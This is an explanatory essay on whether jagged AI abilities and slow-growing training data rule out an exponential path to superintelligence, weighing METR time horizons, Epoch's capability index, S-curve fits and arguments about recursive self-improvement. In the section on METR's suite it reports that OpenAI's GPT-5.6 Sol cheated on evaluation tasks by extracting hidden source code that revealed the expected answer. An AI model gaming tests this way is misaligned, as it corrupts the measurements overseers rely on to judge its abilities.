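# Whether uneven AI abilities and slow-growing training data rule out an exponential path to superintelligence

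## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, have improved so quickly in the 2020s that many of the people who build and study them expect AI to take over most of the work of building better AI. On that view, each advance would speed up the next, and AI would improve exponentially or faster until it far exceeded the best people at nearly everything. Sceptics point out that today's models are strong where developers have trained them and oddly weak elsewhere, and that the training material for each further skill takes time to gather. They argue that progress cannot accelerate like this if it has to wait for that material. Their opponents answer that AI already speeds up the work of improving AI, and that later models will need much less material or will make their own.

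### How developers make a model

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers have a neural network, in effect a huge collection of adjustable numbers, predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text, and they adjust the numbers slightly each time to improve the predictions. People wrote most of that text, such as books, articles, forum threads and computer code, for reasons unrelated to AI. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026), Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, estimated that the leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, while a person encounters about 200 million words' worth between birth and adulthood. By his estimate, the models train on between fifty thousand and a million times as much text as a person encounters in that time.

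A pretrained model can continue almost any text, but it has had no practice at finishing a job. Reinforcement learning provides that practice in a training environment, which is a simulated task with tools and automatic scoring. The model attempts the task many times, and developers adjust the model so that the steps in successful attempts become more likely. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel gives the example of a software project with one feature missing. A thousand copies of the model try to write the feature at once, each in an identical copy of the project. A real online shop would detect and block bots that practised this way at its checkout, so the environment's builders must first make a replica of the shop. Patel thinks no replica would be adequate for an election campaign or a court case.

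The training also requires some attempts to succeed, because otherwise it has nothing to reinforce. Developers therefore pay experts for worked examples and scoring guides, which give the model some chance of success at the start. Patel thinks each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, and he points to job listings for people who will convert old documents into polished Word files or draft realistic securities filings. Building the environments also takes labour. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) relays an account from Mechanize, a company that builds them, in which one engineer spends a week on each environment and fixes a single observed failure.

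Developers first trained models on internet text that had accumulated over decades at no cost to them, but the later stages of training rely largely on material that someone has to create for the purpose. The sceptics base their argument on this change.

### AGI, superintelligence and the loop

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive work, but writers draw the line in different places. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel counts a system as AGI if it could completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. In *Lossy self-improvement* (March 2026), Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains language models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, uses a looser, colloquial definition of AGI as a drop-in replacement for most remote workers. Lambert thinks the current wave of progress could cross that threshold, while Patel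 expects AGI in a decade or two. They may disagree partly because their definitions differ.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly every cognitive task. Under this definition, a system that outdid every living mathematician and programmer but could not run a restaurant would not qualify. Much of the dispute is about such systems.

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. According to Lambert, the popular version of the idea assumes that the loop is closed, so that models keep producing their successors, that each generation brings bigger improvements than the last, and that no friction slows the process. If all three assumptions hold, the result is an intelligence explosion, in which each gain takes less time than the one before. The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, whose 1965 model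 Lambert discusses in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* (April 2025).

Lambert expects models to become central to their own development without causing an intelligence explosion, because friction will offset the acceleration. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue instead, in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, that once AI automates AI research, the feedback could overcome diminishing returns even if only the software improves.

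### The argument in six premises

Sceptics have put forward the parts of the argument in separate essays and with different emphases. Assembled, the parts make this chain:

1. A model's abilities are uneven, and they follow what its developers trained it on.
2. Gains in coding and AI research therefore do not carry over to everything else.
3. Each further skill needs data of its own.
4. That data accumulates about linearly, with roughly the same amount arriving each year.
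5. Returns to data diminish: each further batch of the same size buys less improvement than the last.
6. So general capability will not grow exponentially.

This six-step argument is a reconstruction from several writers' work. None of them states all six, and most would want to reword at least one.

Premise 1, that abilities follow training, is widely accepted. Reed, a former researcher at the institute GovAI, says models get good at what they have the chance to practise. He thinks this explains how a system can outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam and still lose at tic-tac-toe. He infers that a model superb at AI research would remain a specialist (premise 2), and he sees no reason why abilities would stop being uneven once AI takes over the research.

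Patel draws a similar conclusion from the companies' behaviour. He argued in December 2025 that if they expected their models to learn on the job soon, they would have little reason to train them to use PowerPoint now. That doesn't quite follow, since a company might do so because customers will pay for it this year. By June 2026 Patel was calling it an open empirical question whether reinforcement learning on enough different tasks would produce general skill. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the 2025 paper on software explosions, has written the fullest reply to the sceptics, Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). Even he concedes there that what models learn by reinforcement learning still generalises rather poorly.

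Patel and Reed both hold that each skill needs its own data (premise 3), but for different reasons. Patel's reason is that models learn inefficiently, needing demonstrations from hundreds of experts where a person needs one teacher. A better learning method would fix that. Reed thinks that for most jobs the relevant data does not exist. People have written a great deal about negotiating and managing but have recorded almost none of the steps they take when doing either, so even a perfectly efficient learner would have nothing to learn from until companies put AI to work in the economy. Better algorithms would therefore not make an exponential path possible if Reed is right, but they might if only Patel is.

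The claim that data accumulates linearly (premise 4) is the weakest premise as worded. In *A Stargate for Data* (2026), Will Depue makes a similar claim when he writes that the speed of automating the economy will depend directly on people's ability to collect data about it. But he also estimates that developers spend about $7 billion a year with outside data suppliers and expects that to exceed $100 billion by 2030, which would mean spending nearly doubles every year rather than growing linearly. The amount of data may grow more slowly than spending, since prices may climb as the data that is easy to collect runs out.

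Lambert's April 2025 post makes part of this argument. He writes that researchers solve domains when they focus on them, "not really by accident", and that the key is always the data, but he doesn't say how fast data grows. These writers do seem to share the belief that much of the missing data arrives at the pace of human work in the outside world. Calling data growth "linear" simplifies that belief and perhaps misrepresents it.

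*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in about 2023, is the closest early statement of the last part of the chain. Its author, who has a doctorate in computational neuroscience, argued that models need exponentially growing data for linear improvement (premise 5) and that testing ideas in the real world is slow manual work, so progress should flatten as AI approaches the limits of human knowledge. The point about rates comes from a commenter, who wrote that as long as people must gather the new information, their speed will not rise in step with the AI's.

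Taken literally, slow data and diminishing returns imply slower progress than the sceptics' argument requires. Suppose each equal step in a skill takes ten times as much data as the step before, and data arrives at a constant rate. If the first step takes a year, the second takes another ten years and the third another hundred. That is far slower than linear progress, and nobody has observed such a slowdown in coding. If data grew exponentially, the same diminishing returns would produce linear progress. A sceptic who wants only to deny exponential growth in capability can therefore give up premise 4, provided that the returns to data really are that poor and nothing else improves.

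Lambert reaches the conclusion (premise 6) largely for different reasons. In Interconnects' *Thoughts on The Curve* (October 2025), he recounts a dinner at which Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, summed up Lambert's position. In Greenblatt's summary, the difficulty of scaling up computing power would cancel the gains from better engineering tools, so progress would feel linear. Lambert thought this left out another obstacle, which is that AI systems grow more complicated as they improve and so become harder to improve further. Neither version relies on training data. In March 2026 he again expected the trend to look "more linear than exponential" in retrospect, and again mostly because of friction in research and in the organisations that do it. Refuting the data premises would therefore leave most of Lambert's case intact, and Reed's case does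 not depend on those frictions.

### The reply from speed

People who give the main reply accept much of this but argue that faster research may more than make up for scarce data. AI tools let researchers write code faster, run more experiments in a week and find better training methods sooner.

Greenblatt gave figures for the reply in a comment under Lambert's April 2025 post. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, assumes that AI able to do all the engineering in AI research would make that research about five times faster. Greenblatt expected a speedup closer to three times. The scenario reaches much larger speedups, around twenty-five times, only when AI is better than people at all of the research, including the messy work with data that Lambert had stressed.

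AI progress has probably begun to speed up. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) reports on a November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, the developer of Claude, by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving on benchmarks at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, and that AI itself was probably responsible for most of the current acceleration. This is evidence against the view that better tools merely keep progress level. It is weaker evidence against Reed's position, because benchmark scores can rise quickly without showing how well a model would do jobs that no benchmark covers.

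Lambert now grants much of the reply. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) predicts that models will be superhuman at engineering large computing clusters within a few years. He finds it reasonable that AI will automate pretraining research, or at least model design and data selection, within two to three years. He also expects the cost of a given level of model intelligence to fall near-exponentially. But he denies that any of this will make the models dramatically different in nature.

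Faster experiments alone do not answer that objection, because they do not produce data on how to run a hospital. Davidson argues that rapid research inside a data centre would also find a learning method that needs as few examples as a person does, and that companies could then collect the remaining real-world data within months. Reed doubts that researchers, human or artificial, could recognise such a method without real problems to test it on.

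### Impossible, later, or field by field

Someone who accepts all six premises still has to specify what conclusion they support. People on both sides confuse the claims that superintelligence is impossible, that it will come later than enthusiasts expect, and that it will come one field at a time.

Hardly anyone in this dispute argues that superintelligence is impossible. The forum essay of about 2023 comes closest, guessing that AI will probably top out at the level of a very intelligent person who can hold all of human knowledge in mind. The premises do not support that guess, because they limit how fast capability grows rather than how high it can go. A commenter also pointed out at the time that people learn from little data, so at least one kind of learner does not need trillions of words.

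Patel clearly says "later". He expects AGI in a decade or two, followed by a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" in which many copies of a model learn from the jobs they do and pool the results. Reed also says "later", and says openly that superintelligence is possible. He thinks the world will almost certainly not look remotely normal in fifty years. Lambert is more doubtful than Reed about general superintelligence, but still expects "momentous, socially destabilizing changes" within a few years.

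The first three premises most naturally suggest that superhuman AI abilities would arrive one field at a time. Lambert's October 2026 forecast allows for a world with no economically valuable superhuman abilities outside mathematics and coding. Reed imagines AI companies taking over industries one after another, because owning a business is the surest way to get its data. Spectacular results in a single field are consistent with this picture. Williams reports that in November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, and that others have since verified it independently. Someone who doubts the breadth of AI abilities can accept this result and still ask what has happened in fields such as nursing or procurement.

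The disagreement over delay is smaller than its tone suggests. Davidson agrees that scarce data will slow a software explosion, but would be surprised if it made the explosion take more than twice as long. He guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year after that. Reed, interviewed for Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, expected the accumulated delays in collecting new kinds of data and learning to use them to make the process take several years longer.

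## What it means to call AI progress exponential

In mathematics, a quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same percentage in each equal period of time, though people often use "exponential" to mean "very fast". Whether AI progress is exponential in the mathematical sense depends on the unit we measure it in.

### Four shapes of growth

A quantity grows linearly if it gains the same amount in every period (10, 20, 30, 40) and exponentially if it gains the same percentage (10, 20, 40, 80). The defining feature of exponential growth is a constant doubling time, which can be long. A bank deposit at 1% annual interest grows exponentially but takes about 70 years to double.

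Growth is faster than exponential if the doubling time shrinks. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the previous one. Infinitely many doublings then fit into two years, because 12 + 6 + 3 + … months adds up to 24, so in theory the quantity becomes infinite at the end of the second year. No real quantity does that, but an intelligence explosion would follow such a curve while it lasted.

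Logistic, or S-shaped, growth starts out exponential and then flattens towards a ceiling. It follows x(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))), where K is the ceiling, r sets the speed and t₀ is the inflection point, the date when x is rising fastest and has reached half the ceiling. The percentage growth rate is r(1 − x/K), so at a tenth of the ceiling x is still growing at 90% of its original rate. The early part of an S-curve therefore looks almost exactly like an exponential, and nobody can locate the ceiling from data that end there.

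### METR's time horizon

The best-known evidence for exponential progress comes from METR, the evaluation organisation. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR times people with the right expertise on a set of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results:

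p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's horizon and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ is the logistic curve again, which here turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When t equals h, the term in brackets is zero and p is 50%. METR also uses the same curve to find an 80% horizon, which is always shorter than the 50% one.

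The first version had 170 tasks, including 66 small steps from everyday software work, a broader group in programming, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning, and some open-ended research problems that take an expert about eight hours. In Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the series rises from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

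METR first estimated that time horizons were doubling every seven months. It then enlarged its task suite, and its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave new estimates for 14 models, most of them within the old margins of error. From the new figures, the post *METR Time Horizons* calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year (doubling every 3.6 months), compared with about threefold a year before 2024 (doubling every 7.6 months). By November 2026, the usual figure for the doubling time was four months, as in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review.

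The doubling time is less sensitive to measurement error than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis to include uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is because multiplying every horizon by the same number moves the trend line up or down on a log scale without changing its slope. The slope itself could still be wrong if METR's human testers were stronger on the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

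METR's suite has few tasks long enough to measure the most capable models. Its margin of error for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, but The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks in the current suite are that long. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was even harder to measure because it cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer (METR, 2026). Its time horizon is either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counts such attempts, and METR considers neither figure reliable.

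METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones in an update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America, some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that calls for judgement. For instance, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

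Horizons can also be much shorter on real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam extrapolated METR's series to September 2026 and got an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the leading models. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its internal research tasks, which works out to about 12 minutes. Some of the gap may come from internal tasks that no one could have completed, an objection Naam discusses. Even so, a 12-hour horizon on METR's suite doesn't mean that a model can do a person's full day of work. Horizons also differ from field to field, which is part of the unevenness of AI abilities.

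### Epoch's Capabilities Index

An ordinary benchmark is a poor guide to the shape of progress because its scores cannot exceed 100% and flatten near the top however fast the models are improving. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release.

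The research group Epoch AI gets round this by joining many benchmarks into one scale, Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*. It gives every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness α, and it looks for the values that best reproduce the known results through the formula

score = σ(α(C − D))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch can place an old model and a new one on the same scale, even if no single test suits both, because the benchmarks overlap in difficulty. The leading score has risen roughly linearly since 2024, by about 14 to 15 points a year.

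The size of a point on a capability scale is a convention, as it is with IQ. Gregory Lewis, who examines all the common measures in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (2026), notes that Epoch's score for GPT-5 went from 2.7 to 150 only because Epoch changed the scale. A score of 150 therefore doesn't mean that a model is twice as capable as one with a score of 75.

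### One year, two labels

Suppose that the time horizon doubles every four months and that the index rises 15 points a year. From arbitrary starting values, the two series look like this:

| | Start | 4 months | 8 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 64 hours |
| Capability index | 100 | 105 | 110 | 115 | 130 |

The first row grows exponentially and the second linearly, but both describe the same models over the same two years. The horizon doubles with every 5-point rise in the index, so it equals 2^((index − 100)/5) hours.

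The two measures are related in this way because their formulas are nearly the same. Each converts the difference between a model's ability and a task's difficulty into a success rate. METR's ability term is log h, the logarithm of the horizon, but METR publishes h itself, while Epoch publishes its ability term directly. Lewis found that even METR's raw results, the share of tasks each model completes, rise in roughly straight lines, and that each additional 6% of the tasks corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon.

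Lewis argues that measuring AI ability by the hours people need for a task exaggerates progress, because that time multiplies as the task gets harder for them. A mathematics student may need weeks for a problem that takes a professor an hour, but nobody concludes that the professor has a hundred times the mathematical ability. He also points out that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. Taken at face value, these figures would make that single upgrade a bigger advance than everything in the history of computing up to Opus 4.5.

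Lewis concedes that measuring in hours still has some merit. Employers pay for labour by the hour, so a model that can take on jobs twice as long may be worth about twice as much to them. The horizon is therefore a reasonable unit for questions about economic value, but nobody has a unit for how much cleverer one model is than another.

The sceptics' conclusion that general capability will not grow exponentially is therefore incomplete until they say what they are measuring. A sceptic who cites Epoch's straight line does not contradict an enthusiast who cites METR's curve, because they are using different measures.

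### What survives a change of unit

Some facts about AI progress, such as the date a model first does a particular task, are the same whether progress is measured in hours, points or percentages. In February 2026, Opus 4.6 could solve, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 tasks in METR's suite that take people more than eight hours. From that result, a member of METR's staff concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that agents would probably fail fewer than half of all 24-hour tasks by the end of the year. People can check a forecast like that without first agreeing on a scale for progress.

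A sudden change of pace also remains visible after a change of units, provided each unit's definition stays fixed over time. If the index rises by 15 points a year up to some date and by 30 a year after it, the horizon's doubling time halves on the same date. Any smooth conversion between units stretches the curve by the same factor just before and just after the bend, so the slope still doubles there. Gradual acceleration, however, can appear in one unit and not in another. For example, the horizon gains more hours every year while the index gains the same number of points.

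METR's finding of an acceleration at Anthropic is a claim of this kind. METR used Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) gives the estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If the horizon doubles with every 5 points on the index, a horizon that had been growing eightfold a year would now be growing about fiftyfold. That is a faster exponential, and if the pace keeps rising, growth is faster than exponential. Outsiders have limited means of checking the claim because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration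 is clear only if Anthropic's unreleased models are included. The public models alone fit a steady pace with one jump at Mythos.

An earlier acceleration, in 2024, is less certain because the unit of measurement may have changed at the same time. Both METR's series and Epoch's bend upwards that year, but Lewis suspects that the two share a measurement flaw. Many benchmarks released from 2024 on test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, and these separate models of similar ability about one and a half times as sharply as older benchmarks did. A similar change occurs in METR's suite once models have mastered the very short tasks and are measured on longer ones, which probably also separate them more sharply. After such a change, a constant rate of improvement would look faster. Lewis does not claim to have proved this, but it is a good reason not to treat the two bends as independent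 evidence.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) avoids the difficulty by holding task length constant. Its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. That is a large increase, but two data points cannot show whether the growth is linear or exponential.

### Steady gains from growing inputs

The amount of input needed to reach a given result is a third kind of fact that doesn't depend on the scale used to measure capability. If a developer can match last year's best model with a third of the computing power, the saving is the same on every scale. A well-known complaint about AI progress is also based on comparing inputs with results.

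In January 2025 Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, pointed out that the straight lines in AI companies' charts usually have a logarithmic scale along the bottom. OpenAI's chart for o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, showed accuracy on hard school mathematics rising steadily with computing power, but each equal step along the bottom meant multiplying that power by the same factor. To keep gaining the same number of percentage points, OpenAI would have to keep multiplying its computing power. Ord found that pretraining also yielded small gains for the computing power added. In the chart that did most to persuade companies to build bigger models, halving the model's error took about a million times as much computing power. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used roughly 70 times as much as the model before. Computer scientists usually regard needing exponentially more resources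 for linear gains as a sign that a method is brute force.

The reply is that the inputs have grown exponentially. Ord himself cites estimates from Epoch that computing power for training was growing about fourfold a year, while better methods cut the amount needed for a given result by a factor of about three. As with data, exponential growth in an input produces linear progress despite these diminishing returns, as long as someone keeps funding that growth.

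If the growth in inputs slows, progress slows in proportion but does not stop. Computing power that grows fourfold a year doubles twice a year. If spending levelled off and computing power doubled only every two years as chips got cheaper, its contribution to progress would slow to a quarter of the former pace. Ord's point therefore makes a gradual slowdown likely once budgets reach their limit, unless better methods make up the difference, but it doesn't establish when that would happen.

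Whether returns are diminishing depends partly on the unit of measurement. The horizon in the worked example grew eightfold while computing power grew fourfold. The returns look excellent in hours, because results grew faster than computing power, but terrible in index points, because each further 15 points takes four times as much computing power as the last 15. (Better methods produced part of both gains, so neither figure isolates the effect of computing power.) The sceptics' premise about diminishing returns to data needs a stated unit for the same reason.

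### An S-curve through the same points

If inputs cannot grow forever, the curve must flatten at some point. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) argues that METR's curve might already be flattening. The paper fits a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 models, each the best of its time, the latest from November 2025. The inflection point of the fitted curve is 6 June 2025, whereas METR had reported that an S-curve would put it far in the future.

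Their curve also fit the data much more closely than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of about 27 against 340. The comparison is unfair, as they acknowledge, because they chose their curve to minimise the error in the horizon itself, while METR minimised the error in the logarithm of the horizon. Their fit therefore depends mostly on the few latest models, whose horizons are hundreds of times longer than those of the early models, while METR's gives a percentage error on GPT-2 the same weight as one on GPT-5. The inflection point also depends on the scale. On a logarithmic scale, a logistic curve bends downwards from the start and has no inflection point.

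Ge and colleagues proposed that a model's horizon is the product of a base ability, which comes mainly from pretraining, and a reasoning ability, which companies began to train in earnest with o1 in 2024. In their model, each ability follows an S-curve. They proved that when you multiply several S-curves whose inflection points are spread out in time, the product keeps rising steeply until the last one levels off, because each new technology drives growth as the previous one slows. On this account, the exponential came from a series of separate breakthroughs and will end when they stop. Their fit places the inflection point for base ability in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026.

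*Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, a paper for the 2026 ICML conference, aims only to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are. Its title is bolder than the earlier version's, but the aim is the same. The earlier version says that it does not attempt a rigorous forecast, and it calls continued exponential growth plausible.

Results from later models contradicted the simple S-curve within months. A logistic curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. GPT-5 appeared two months after the fitted inflection point with a horizon of about three hours, so the simple curve implies a ceiling below roughly six hours. Opus 4.6, released in the same month as the preprint, had a horizon of 12 hours. Its margin of error extends down to 5 hours, so that result alone might not have ruled out the curve. But Mythos Preview followed with at least 16 hours, and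 the lowest reading for GPT-5.6 Sol is 11.3 hours.

The two-part model is harder to dismiss. Its predictions are almost the same as those of METR's exponential until about July 2026, so results from AI models released before then cannot show which fits better. METR's November update reported continued exponential gains on some abilities, which is evidence against a plateau, though a few months is a short test.

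In November 2026, OpenAI published how well its models predict text after pretraining alone, which is some evidence of their base ability. Going by the figures in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little, despite being almost three years apart. That is close to what Ge and colleagues had inferred from outside the company, that base ability had stalled and reasoning was driving progress. From GPT-5.3 onwards, however, the pretraining results improved sharply again. Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. If the shape is real, base ability has started to climb again after supposedly levelling off, and Ge and colleagues' model would need a third S-curve to fit it. If another curve can always be added, the model can fit past progress well but is little help in predicting when growth will end.

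### How long a trend should last

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied to the failed curve in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. He accepts that every exponential must eventually flatten but denies that anyone can predict from this when one will. He recounts how forecasters predicted year after year that solar power installations were about to level off, while installations kept growing. He puts the Pennsylvania paper at the top of his list of such mistakes.

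Alexander thinks the best way to predict the end of a trend is to understand what produces it. An engineer who knew the limits of ramjets could have predicted where the airspeed record would stop. For someone who knows nothing about the causes, he recommends Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a process will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. He dates the current era of AI from 2019, which made it seven years old, and calculates a 22% chance that the trend ends within two more years.

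The figure assumes that we are observing the trend at a random moment in its life, so the share of its life that has already passed is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 100%. If a seven-year-old trend ends within two more years, its total life will be under nine years, which means more than 7/9 of it has already passed. The chance of that is 1 − 7/9, or about 22%. Under this assumption, the trend's total lifetime follows a Pareto distribution. The trend has an even chance of lasting at least another seven years, and it could last much longer.

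Alexander admits that this assumption has little support and asks what it even means for AI. The estimate also depends heavily on the start date. The chance that the trend ends within two years falls to 2/11, or 18%, if we count from 2017, his date for the first GPT model, and rises to about half if we count from 2024, when the pace increased. People also choose to write about trends that are growing spectacularly, which may be the ones that have used up their easiest gains. The 22% estimate is best used to correct someone who feels sure that the end must be near, and it carries little weight against actual knowledge of the trend's causes.

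Alexander asks sceptics who claim such knowledge to set out their model, with numbers for things like data centre growth and the speed of algorithmic progress. He himself counts data among the unknowns, because researchers keep finding new ways to generate it and get past apparent limits, and he doesn't know how long they can continue. The sceptics in this dispute do claim to know a cause, which is that training data for new skills arrives slowly. If they are right, Lindy's law doesn't refute them, but they still need figures for how fast the data grows and how much each addition improves AI abilities.

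## Why AI abilities are uneven, and whether they rise together

Slow-arriving data would hold back AI as a whole only if improving each skill required data specific to that skill. If training a model to write software also made it better at negotiating or running a hospital ward, developers could keep improving it at everything with whatever data was easiest to get. The sceptics' main evidence that training doesn't carry over in this way is the unevenness of current models. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a skill can be far behind the others and still be improving just as fast.

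### The jagged frontier

The word "jagged" comes from a 2023 field experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues studied management consultants using AI on realistic tasks. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recounts that AI substantially improved the consultants' work on some tasks and made it worse on others that seemed similar. The researchers called the boundary between the two kinds of task a "jagged technological frontier".

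In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, applied the word to the models themselves, calling this "jagged intelligence". One of his standard examples, relayed in dsebastien's *Jagged Intelligence*, is a model that can restructure a 100,000-line program but tells someone who wants to wash a car to walk to the car wash because it is only fifty metres away.

The fullest case that the unevenness will last is *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk that Helen Toner of CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gave in October 2025 and published. One of her examples was a small shop that Anthropic had Claude run in its office. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and chatted with customers. But it also hesitated over an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15, and sold metal cubes at a loss because it hadn't looked up what they cost.

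Many people expect such failures to disappear once AI can do everything a remote worker does, or once it can automate AI research and so fix its own weaknesses. Toner grants that they may be right, but objects that they consider only where the trend ends. She argues that the order in which abilities arrive, and the gaps between them, will determine much of what happens before then. She does not conclude that progress will be slow or harmless, and she thinks AI could still surpass people at most things in the long run.

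Individual examples go out of date quickly. *Cognitive Dark Matter*, a 2026 paper on what AI lacks, acknowledges that developers might fix a weakness it describes before publication. But the contrast between strong and weak abilities has lasted. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), cites a 2026 case in which AI translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Yet when METR asked models to design AI evaluations, which is ordinary work for its staff, the models produced nothing useful.

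Researchers now also use "jagged" for several other irregularities. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) lists cases where larger models do worse than smaller ones, where longer reasoning lowers accuracy, or where performance collapses once a problem passes a certain complexity. The sceptics' argument concerns only unevenness across tasks.

### Where the unevenness comes from

The contents of the training data explain part of the unevenness. GPT-4 played much better chess than GPT-3.5. According to cussid-huaz's notes, also titled *Jagged Intelligence*, Karpathy attributes the improvement largely to someone at OpenAI adding a lot of chess data, although it looked like the effect of a bigger model.

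How well an AI does a task depends on whether its training data records people doing the task or only talking about it. Reed uses the card game Dominion as a test. Players have published plenty of strategy advice, and Claude writes persuasively about the game but isn't great at playing it. He compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Programming is the main exception, because the text programmers produce is the work itself.

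Developers can also train a model much more extensively on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as writing code that passes tests or solving math problems. Reinforcement learning can then run through millions of attempts without a person reviewing any of them. Toner contrasts this with planning a child's summer, where a parent has to fit together camps of different lengths while considering reviews and the plans of the child's friends. The job isn't intellectually demanding, but nobody has a way to score it automatically. Business strategy is even harder to score because the results may take years to appear.

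AI performance also depends on the form a task takes. The leading models of 2024 answered about half the questions correctly on GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science, but struggled to determine whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. While running an online T-shirt shop, Gemini reported a series of technical bugs, but all except one were its own failures to click in the right place. Much office work is awkward for models for a similar reason. A colleague of Toner's manages grants through several clumsy university websites, with partly outdated guidance, and needs to know whom to phone when something doesn't work. None of this can be pasted into a model the way a programmer can paste in a whole codebase.

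Finally, models may lack some general faculty that people use everywhere. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) emphasises metacognition, which means monitoring one's own work and changing course when it goes badly. It describes a model that repeatedly failed at a problem about chess positions, although it could have checked the positions with a chess library it had already imported. People can recover from a run of errors by changing course, even when they are worse than the model at each step. The paper also says that models have difficulty updating their knowledge, which is close to Patel's complaint that they lack lasting memory and don't learn on the job.

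These causes have different implications for the sceptics' argument. If a model is bad at a thousand jobs because nobody has recorded or scored them, developers face roughly a thousand separate fixes. But one good fix would improve all of them at once if the cause is poor vision or a failure to retain what the model learned yesterday. We can't tell which is the case from the unevenness alone.

### The human yardstick

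Abilities look jagged only relative to some standard of which tasks are equally hard, and that standard is nearly always how hard people find them. Genewein and colleagues list as an open question whether jaggedness is a fundamental property of AI or an artefact of the comparison with people.

Human abilities are also uneven, and would look very uneven if a pocket calculator were the standard. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) points out that people routinely fail at large-scale arithmetic, which is trivial for a machine, and that their competence reflects the narrow range of tasks to which they have adapted.

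In theory, intelligence can be measured without comparing AI to humans. Genewein and colleagues use the Legg-Hutter score, an agent's average performance over all tasks that a computer could simulate, with more weight on simpler tasks. Given ideal algorithms, the score rises smoothly with computing power. But two systems with the same average may be good at very different things, so general intelligence in this sense can rise smoothly however uneven the individual abilities are. Nobody can compute the score exactly, so it can't settle in practice whether abilities rise together.

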